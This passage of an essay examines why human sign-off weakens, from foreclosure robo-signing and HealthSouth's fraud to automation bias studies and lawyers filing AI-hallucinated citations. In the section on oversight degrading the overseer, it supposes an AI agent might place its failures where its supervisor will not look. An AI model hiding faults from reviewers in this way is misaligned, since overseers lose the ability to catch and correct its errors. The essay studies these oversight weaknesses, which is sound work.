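ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* collects testimony from other lenders that resembles GMAC's. A OneWest Bank employee spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and trusted an outside contractor to have checked it. A Chase employee said she lacked personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". At GMAC, Stephan said his staff did not verify anything.

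GMAC stopped foreclosures in 23 states after the testimony became known, according to ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer, Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*. The attorneys general of all 50 states began a joint investigation. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states (Department of Justice, *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*). The settlement required the companies to adopt standards meant to end what people now called robo-signing, and it also covered other abuses. Bank of America's share of the cost was nearly $12 billion, according to the *Fact Sheet* from HUD, the federal housing department.

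The banks insisted that they had not wrongfully evicted anyone. If most of the borrowers were behind on their payments, most of the unread affidavits were roughly right about the debt, which may be why the practice lasted. A judge who receives a plausible affidavit and no reply from the homeowner has little reason to ask how long the signer spent on it, and it was a volunteer with time for a single case who found out.

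In October 2010 New York's courts responded by also requiring the lender's lawyer to sign, affirming that he or she had taken reasonable steps to verify the papers, including asking the bank. According to Insurance Journal's *New York to Hold Lawyers Accountable on Foreclosures* (2010), the rule covered nearly 78,000 pending cases. A bank can make almost any employee a signing officer, and Stephan had no professional licence to lose, but a lawyer has one and could face discipline for filing defective papers.

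### HealthSouth's finance chiefs

Congress introduced its best-known signature requirement in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom that the companies' chief executives said they had known nothing about. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' reports, with up to 20 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The requirement's effect is difficult to isolate because it applied to more than 12,000 companies, leaving no obvious unaffected group for comparison, and arrived at about the same time as many other reforms.

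Signature requirements changed companies' paperwork. In the *Washington Post*'s *Law on CEO Awareness on Trial With HealthSouth's Scrushy* (2005), the head of a trade group for finance officials estimated that about 90% of public companies also made the heads of their business units sign internal certifications. She thought this useful because headquarters would know where to look if a manager refused to sign. These certifications also give a chief executive assurances from subordinates to show a jury.

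HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, was already committing fraud when the certification rule took effect. From 1996 its accounting staff had added about $2.7 billion of fictitious income to the books. All five finance chiefs who served during those years later pleaded guilty. Annual reports and audits had required signatures throughout. The conspirators gave the auditors false documents, but prosecutors alleged that they made few if any false entries at facilities where state regulators required a separate audit. If so, the extra audits deterred them only from falsifying those facilities' accounts.

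Less than a week after the act passed, Weston Smith, the finance chief in August 2002, told a colleague that he "just couldn't sign the certifications and was quitting". Some of the accounting staff, who had no certification to sign, also told their supervisors that they would make no more false entries. According to the indictment in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, then helped devise a plan. The company would stop inflating its income and blame the fall in profit on a change in Medicare payments, but keep more than $1 billion of fictitious assets on its books. Smith would become finance chief of a division that the company was about to spin off and whose accounts were thought to be clean.

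Smith reluctantly signed under pressure from his co-workers, and HealthSouth filed the false certification on 14 August. By the end of the month, Tadd McVay had replaced him as the company's fifth finance chief, according to CFO magazine. The next quarterly report, in November, carried another false certification, this time with a different signer. In March 2003 Smith went to the authorities, and the fraud collapsed.

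Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. His lawyers said he signed what his subordinates gave him and knew nothing of the fraud. Prosecutors had testimony from his former finance chiefs and secret recordings of conversations, but no document that tied him to the scheme. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts (Corporate Crime Reporter). By that autumn fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Crumpler Trial Continues* (2005).

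The false-certification charge did not help the prosecutors. As a lawyer explained in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, a jury that believed Scrushy knew of the fraud would also have concluded that his certification was false. But the certification couldn't prove that he knew. Congress had wanted to stop chief executives from pleading ignorance, but that defence still succeeded in the first trial.

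### When the signature made a difference

Smith had taken part in the fraud for years and knew that the accounts were false, but from August 2002 a signature could send him to prison. British audit partners were in a similar but milder position, since their names would appear on accounts that they had the power to examine. In both cases the rule put a new personal risk on somebody who understood the document. Form AP added little risk, and moving a signature line adds none. Stephan could in theory have faced a perjury charge, but he had signed for about two years with no evidence that the risk worried him.

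The risk also has to fall on people who sign without looking. If the law punishes only those who knew that a statement was false, a senior signer is safer not knowing, and a company can arrange for him not to know. New York's rule for foreclosure lawyers avoids this problem by requiring the lawyer to affirm that he or she has checked, and Rule 11 avoids it by imposing a duty of reasonable inquiry. Someone outside the organisation still has to test now and then whether signers meet such a duty, as Cox did, and the duty achieves little if the signer has only 58 seconds to check.

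The audit studies cannot separate the two functions of a signer, because discretionary accruals fall both when a partner corrects an honest but careless estimate and when she refuses to accept an inflated one. The British result is therefore decent evidence that a personal signature can make a signer more careful, but much weaker evidence that it makes her more willing to refuse. HealthSouth is the more direct test of refusal. Smith gave in within days. His refusal may have led to a promise to stop inflating income, but the fictitious assets stayed on the books until he reported the fraud seven months later.

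## Why does review weaken when AI does the underlying work?

Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits without reading most of what they said, and AI was not involved. Someone who reviews and signs off on AI output can end up in much the same position, even if her employer gives her time and wants her to be thorough. A psychologist described most of the reasons more than forty years ago in a short paper about industrial control rooms.

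*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated plants because they thought human operators were unreliable. They then left operators with the tasks they could not automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Rescuing a failing plant takes more skill than running one that is working normally, but an operator who only watches gets less practice. The irony is therefore that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator.

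A signer who approves AI-produced work has roughly the same job as this plant operator. She has more time to think, since a court filing can usually wait an hour, but she has no equivalent of the plant's alarms to warn her that a set of accounts is misleading.

### Less knowledge, less time and fewer errors to find

Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They kept in mind predictions and earlier decisions about the process, which took time to build up. Someone who takes over an automated plant in a hurry has none of this knowledge and must act on very little information.

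A lawyer who drafted a motion herself remembers which precedent fitted badly and which facts the client was vague about. If a junior colleague drafted it, she can ask him, and he may look uncomfortable. An AI system's draft may be just as good, but nobody in the office has worked through those problems. This affects whether people refuse to take part in wrongdoing, as well as whether they catch errors. The HealthSouth accounting staff who balked at making more false entries knew about the fraud because they had made the earlier ones.

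Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person monitoring it has an "impossible task", since they can judge only whether the results look acceptable. That is probably too strong for many sign-off roles, because some work is much easier to check than to produce. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes even if she would never have found the case herself. Bainbridge's description fits better where the signer would have to repeat the whole analysis to check it, as with a complicated structural calculation.

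She also has more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which covers AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than its user can read them, and users who keep getting these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. At Anthropic, where code per engineer rose 45-fold, a reviewer who doubled her hours would still have less than a twentieth as much time for each piece of code as before.

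Errors also become rare, which makes them harder to notice. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and signing a document requires even less of them.

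Suppose a signer reviews 20 documents a day. If human drafters make a serious mistake in one document in 20, she finds about one a day and has good reason to keep looking. If an AI system makes one in 2,000, she will see a mistake about once every 100 working days. After months of faultless documents, she may reasonably conclude that close reading wastes her time.

### Why a sensible signer reads less

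The economists Aghion and Tirole model this choice in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their interests are not too far apart, she does better to accept his proposal. He then has the real authority, and her approval is a formality.

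To apply the model to sign-off, put the signer in the boss's place and an AI system, or the team that runs it, in the subordinate's. The signer decides how hard to study the matter. With probability *E* she learns all about the options and picks the one that is best for her, which is worth *B*. Otherwise she learns nothing and has to rely on the proposer. The proposer is informed with probability *e*, and then puts forward the option that it prefers. In the simplest version, *α* is the chance that this is also the signer's best option, and a bad proposal is worth nothing to her. Her expected gain is

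*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − the cost of her effort.

Aghion and Tirole assume only that each extra bit of study costs more than the last. If the cost is *cE*²/2, the signer should go on studying until the next bit costs as much as it gains her, which happens at

*E* = *B*(1 − *eα*)/*c*, up to a maximum of 1.

The signer gains less from reading proposals as they get better. If *B* equals *c*, and a human subordinate is informed half the time and makes proposals that suit her 80% of the time, her optimal effort is 0.60. With an AI system that is informed 95% of the time and makes proposals that suit her 98% of the time, it falls to about 0.07. She reads less because further study would take more effort than it was worth to her, not because she is lazy or careless.

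Review weakens further as the volume of work grows. If the signer supervises several proposers and the burden on her depends on her total effort, she studies each proposal a tenth as much when there are ten times as many. Her study of even the human subordinate's work would then fall to 0.06. Aghion and Tirole also find that urgent decisions get a more cursory look, which helps explain why Emil Bove's one-hour deadline was useful to him.

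The signer in their model loses nothing by approving a proposal unread, and they note that the result depends on this. A real signer may face a lawsuit or lose her licence. The following extension is illustrative and does not come from their paper. Let *L* be the signer's loss if someone discovers that she approved a bad proposal, and *d* the chance of discovery. Her expected loss from each bad approval is *dL*, and her optimal effort rises by *e*(1 − *α*)*dL*/*c*. If *dL* is ten times *B*, her effort with the AI system rises from 0.07 to about 0.26.

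| | Human proposer | AI proposer | AI proposer, with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer's best effort | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Chance that a bad proposal gets past her | 40% | 93% | 74% |
| Bad approvals in 1,000 cases | 40 | 18 | 14 |

With the AI system, the organisation approves fewer than half as many bad proposals, even though the signer hardly reads them. If her job is only to catch honest errors, there is little to object to. But she now approves 93% of the bad proposals that reach her, up from 40%, and that rate matters to someone who wants a dishonest document signed.

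Liability helps less than one might hope, because it only matters in the rare cases where the proposal is bad. It can also make the signer refuse to sign anything she hasn't understood. In this version of the model, she prefers refusing to signing blind once *dL* exceeds *αB*/(1 − *α*). That threshold is 4*B* for the human subordinate and 49*B* for the AI system. A penalty that would stop her from signing a subordinate's work unread might therefore not stop her from doing the same with a very reliable machine's work.

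The model also treats *α* as fixed and known to the signer, but she has to estimate it from experience. A leader who noticed that she had stopped reading could send her two years of honest documents and then a dishonest one, and her estimate would still be 98%.

An experiment gives the basic prediction some support. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a similar model, in which people make less effort as AI gets better, and then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications, according to Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the poorer AI, Big Think reports. Those with the poorer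 AI stayed alert and got better at working with it. A signer might well try harder than these recruiters, who had no licence at stake.

### Automation bias

Experiments with doctors suggest that a wrong recommendation can mislead people even while they are looking at the evidence, whereas in the economic model a signer who studies a proposal judges it correctly. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, under which it leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a recommendation they should have rejected.

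Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, once with AI advice and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The software showed a confidence level for each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on its advice when that level was low.

Overall, the advice raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the average reading time from 14 seconds to about nine. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes with AI help. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the software was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. The researchers attributed those 132 mistakes to automation bias. All 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards denied that the software had misled them.

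The 45.5% figure probably overstates the effect, because people change their minds about difficult scans from one sitting to the next, with or without advice. On the scans that the software got wrong, clinicians also switched from a wrong answer to the right one about 64 times, against the software's advice. Their accuracy on those scans was about 77% when they worked alone and about 67% with the misleading advice, a net drop of roughly ten percentage points.

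An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

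When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The knee clinicians had explicit warnings and a confidence display, which may explain some of the difference. It is also easier to sway a rating on a scale than a judgement about whether a ligament has torn. And the researchers made up the suggestions the radiologists saw, with an error rate that few hospitals would tolerate in a real product.

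A dishonest leader might use good suggestions to build a signer's trust, as happened with the first ten mammograms. Ten were apparently enough to make specialists doubt what they could see for themselves, and a signer who has worked with a reliable system for a year has seen thousands.

Giving reviewers an explanation to check alongside an AI's output may not help them catch its errors. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) reports a randomised study of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Ordinary AI models improved their diagnoses, while systematically biased models made them worse. Image-based explanations of the model's output did not undo the harm.

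A biased model is a closer analogy for deliberate wrongdoing than a model that makes scattered mistakes. Someone trying to get improper documents past a signer would want the system to err in the same direction every time, with output that appears just as confident.

### Whether the skill itself fades

Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate when people stop using them, and that people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. The best-known evidence that AI could have this effect on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

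In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was switched on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of about 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Only four of the doctors improved, and the overall rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

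The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the clinics had also become busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. The doctors may have been in more of a hurry, or the new patients may have had fewer growths to find. Records of how long each doctor spent looking would have helped to explain the fall, but the researchers had none.

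Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the study measured a change in attention more than a loss of ability. A signer's attention could decline much faster than her professional skill, though it might also be easier to restore.

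By contrast, a longer study found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without the software, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial in the journal that published the study. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, while weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. The editorial also notes that the research team included developers of the software.

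*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a reply in the same journal, points out, however, that in the same data doctors found larger adenomas and cancers significantly more often without the software than with it. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the examinations without it. The reply suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed. But the possibility is serious for signers, who could spend their time on the small discrepancies that an AI tool highlights and overlook a large one that it does not.

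The two colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether experts lose their skill. Both involved doctors who had learned to work without AI, so they don't show what happens to people who learn the job with AI from the start, and this may be the larger risk. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An auditor who signs in 2040 may never have tested a set of accounts by hand.

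### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. In their August 2026 paper, they combine these mechanisms into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight takes attention, judgment and knowledge of the field. Supervising an AI agent wears out the supervisor's attention and gives her little chance to practise her judgment or use her knowledge. As the agent becomes more capable, she does less of the work herself and is less prepared for the rare case that needs her.

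They give the example of experienced software developers who take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Each shortcut saves time and usually works. The developers also lose their familiarity with the code, and then struggle to fix even simple problems.

Bainbridge's irony applies to AI too, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that the automated plants she described did not have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will make the next version more confident and easier to skim, and its users will scrutinise it even less. In a worse case, an agent that could predict which parts of its work its supervisor would not inspect might put its failures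 there.

The paper describes this loop as a possibility and offers no measurements of it in practice. The loop might not run directly through a sign-off role, since a law firm need not send its partners' approvals to an AI developer. But ordinary competition could have a similar effect, because a firm choosing between two drafting tools will be tempted by the one whose drafts its partners sign with fewer questions.

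One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but point out that a tired reader has to read an explanation with the same worn-out attention, and may trust the system more merely because it supplied one. The biased-model experiment supports this point.

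A third objection is that well-aligned AI will make close oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people is a poor way to get one. Sign-off roles would also still serve a purpose however good the technology becomes, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would act unlawfully if the owner wanted it to.

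The case for fatigue is stronger than the case for lasting damage to reviewers' judgment. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to write, program or diagnose, or consists of developers' complaints of boredom. The objection about adaptation also deserves more weight than it has been given, because the better doctors in the Japanese study seem to have learned from their software. It is fairly safe to say that people pay less attention to a system that seldom needs them, but it is much less clear whether years of approving AI work would make them permanently worse at judging it.

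### When people and AI do better together

Human review can improve results even when the AI is good. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, she detects its errors and decides whether to override it. At the most demanding, called synergy, she relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so the two together may do better than either alone.

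In the knee experiment, the clinicians and the software achieved synergy despite automation bias. The software alone was right on about 91% of the scans and the clinicians alone on 87%, but together they reached 96%. Even the nine specialists in sports injuries, who were more accurate than the software, improved from 96.5% alone to 98.2% with its help. Good advice corrected a mistake about six times as often as wrong advice replaced a correct answer.

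The conditions were favourable to review, however. Each clinician could see the scan and form an opinion within seconds. The software was wrong about once in 11 scans, often enough to keep people on their guard, and it tended to make different mistakes from the clinicians. Someone signing off long AI-generated files that are almost always right will find it much harder to form an independent opinion and has much less reason to stay alert.

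Better tools can improve a reviewer's chances of catching errors. The Chinese researchers estimated what would have happened if the software had withheld its advice on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Cases of automation bias would have fallen by 41.7%, while only 3.2% of the helpful corrections would have been lost. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6%. The researchers calculated these figures from existing answers and did not repeat the test with the advice withheld.

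*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, tested the same idea using a second model that decides when to withhold the first one's predictions. The combination could do better than people alone. But withholding predictions helped only when the person was better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, showing people all its predictions worked best. A tool that protects human judgment in this way therefore becomes less useful for catching errors as the AI overtakes the person, as may happen in many professions.

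Whether a signatory refuses to sign depends heavily on who controls the tool. A company that wants accurate accounts has good reason to give its finance chief software that flags mistakes. But a chief executive who wants false accounts can have the same software set to ignore the false entries, and a finance chief who relies on its warnings will take their absence as a sign that the accounts are correct.

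## Do lawyers still check the court filings they sign?

The recruiters and doctors in these experiments risked little by trusting the software too much, but a lawyer who files an AI system's draft without reading it can lose money, a client or a licence. AI systems sometimes invent court decisions that look genuine, an error known as a hallucination. An opponent can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, and judges often describe in their rulings what went wrong. Court filings are therefore the best record so far of what signers do when AI has drafted the work.

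### What the signature promises

A lawyer who signs a filing under Rule 11 certifies that it has a proper purpose, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will have, and that its arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. Courts ask what a reasonable lawyer would have checked, so honest ignorance is no defence.

The duty of candour is narrower than Rule 11. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to a court and requires her to correct one she has already made. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing without looking it up breaks Rule 11 but probably not the duty of candour. She breaks both if she then learns that the case doesn't exist and leaves it in.

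Senior lawyers must also supervise their juniors and assistants. Gan explains in *The AI Accountability Reckoning* that in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the bar association applied this duty to AI, so managers need policies and training on using it. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

Under model rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw from a case if staying would mean breaking the law or the professional rules. She usually needs the judge's permission, and the judge can order her to continue. She doesn't have to withdraw over one improper motion if the client accepts her refusal to sign or file it.

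### From one brief to more than 2,000 decisions

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief. He was not admitted to the federal court in Manhattan, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the cases it cited. At least six of them did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge asked about them, the two men stood by the cases and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly for this response.

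Castel attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then added the fake case's full text and linked its citations. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who looked it up would have found it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. By the end of 2025 his database held 712, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and the total reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

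Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries in October. A few entries name more than one type of party or none of the main ones.

| American decisions in the database, October 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 so far | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers' entries that record a professional sanction | 116 |
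| Lawyers' entries that record a sum of money to pay | 158 |
| Lawyers' entries with a sum of $5,000 or more | 69 |

Most of the people who signed these filings were not lawyers, so they had no licence to lose, and many had no subscription to a legal database. Lawyers account for about 39% of the entries. Only a fifth of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, and about a quarter record a payment, with a median of $3,000. The rest include warnings and orders to explain.

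A client who signs a filing alongside a lawyer also takes on a duty to check it. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher of directories accused a competitor of copying errors that the publisher had planted in its listings as traps. The publisher's president and its lawyers signed the request for an emergency order. The judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten supposed errors were correct entries. The trial court ordered the publisher to pay $13,866, and the Supreme Court upheld the penalty because a client who signs must also make a reasonable inquiry.

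That case was about false facts, but Rule 11 treats baseless legal arguments differently. Since 1993, it has barred judges from imposing a monetary sanction on a represented client for such an argument. If a client signs a brief full of invented precedents, the lawyer therefore has to pay any monetary sanction under that rule.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

Large firms make these errors too, so overwork in small practices does not fully explain them. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent firms, filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, and opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors (Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*).

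Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, heard about the errors on 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later. In his letter, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), he said the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies. The firm required two training modules and told lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its separate process for reviewing citations also missed the false ones.

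The letter listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. Some fixed human slips in citation format, so the AI made fewer mistakes than that. The firm then reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

Sullivan & Cromwell had money, trained staff and strong reasons to get the citations right, so client pressure to file something false is an unlikely explanation. But the motion was urgent, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, urgent papers get less careful review.

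### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court dealt with hallucinated material, not all bad filings, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, gives a rough rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023. But those cases include many in which nobody used AI, and the count of hallucinations leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed.

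Estimates of AI use would give a better denominator. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. But a lawyer may have carefully checked a complaint that was drafted with AI.

Some errors that opponents catch also never lead to a court decision. Before asking a court for Rule 11 sanctions, a party must normally give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing, so a lawyer who withdraws it in that time may never appear in the database.

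The larger gap is in which errors people can catch. Anyone can use a free search tool to check whether a cited case exists, but other errors take more work to find, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Somebody has to read a case to discover that it does not support the point it is cited for. A lawyer has to know the client and the dispute to notice that a brief gives up an argument the client could have won. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up such arguments needlessly.

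Software can help with some of this checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a busy lawyer might soon learn to ignore the warnings. The agent also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in briefs that people had written before these AI systems existed.

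### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Charlotin's database held 712 decisions when 2026 began. If these figures cover the whole database, it now has about 940 from before that year, so he must have found more than 200 of them later. He will probably find more from recent months too. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about an error they now see often.

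Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the figures are weak evidence of whether lawyers read what they sign, because better models would make invented cases rarer even if lawyers' checking had not changed. But progress has been uneven. When Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to successive ChatGPT models, the share of invented citations fell from about 25% with the earliest model to 1.2% with a 2024 version, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

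Individual cases don't suggest that sanctions deter lawyers much. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited another at the end of the next sentence (Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). A lawyer in New York kept filing false citations despite court orders and the threat of sanctions, National Law Review reports. The judge ended the case as a sanction, so his client lost, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

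In another case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. Despite this warning, the lawyer asked Claude, the system that needed checking, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

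These are only the people the courts caught, so they can't show how many others became more careful. But the usual penalty is modest. Suppose that checking a brief takes two hours, for which the lawyer could otherwise bill a total of $600. A $3,000 fine alone makes the check worthwhile only if she thinks she has more than a 20% chance of paying it if she doesn't check. Embarrassment and the risk to her licence raise the stakes, and some courts have increased the penalties. Oregon's appeal court charges $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for a fabricated quotation, ComplexDiscovery reports. A federal court in Oregon applied the formula in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the total, including the other side's legal fees, exceeded $110,000.

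Judges have also made penalties depend on what lawyers do after somebody finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit errors but a weaker reason to read the draft beforehand, particularly if they expect an apology to get them out of trouble.

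### England: supervised staff and an AI law firm

English courts have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI system had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

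English courts have also had to decide how much legal work a qualified person may delegate. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the "conduct of litigation" to authorised people, mainly solicitors. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a senior employee without a practising certificate had done much of the work on a case. The High Court held in 2025 that supervision by a solicitor did not make this lawful. But the Court of Appeal later allowed unauthorised staff to carry out such tasks on behalf of an authorised person who keeps responsibility for them and arranges proper direction, supervision and control.

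The court left the details to the regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has said it is reviewing its guidance. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, would like the SRA to specify how much review AI-generated work needs and when a solicitor must sign it off. He points out in the *Law Gazette* that the Act does not define when software stops being a solicitor's tool and starts, in substance, to conduct the litigation.

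In May 2025 the SRA announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a firm that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software drafts letters and court papers, with prices starting at £2 for a polite reminder, and needs the client's approval before each step. The regulator said the software would not be able to propose case law, which rules out the most notorious error, citing cases that don't exist. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces.

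One of the founders, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and move to sampling as the firm grew. The £2 fee for a letter doesn't cover much of a solicitor's time. Sampling is a sensible way to catch the software's errors, because if he read one claim in 20, he would soon notice a fault that recurred in hundreds of them. But there would be a 95% chance that he didn't read a particular claim, so he would probably miss a single client who was lying about a debt.

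### Is the lawyer only a fuse?

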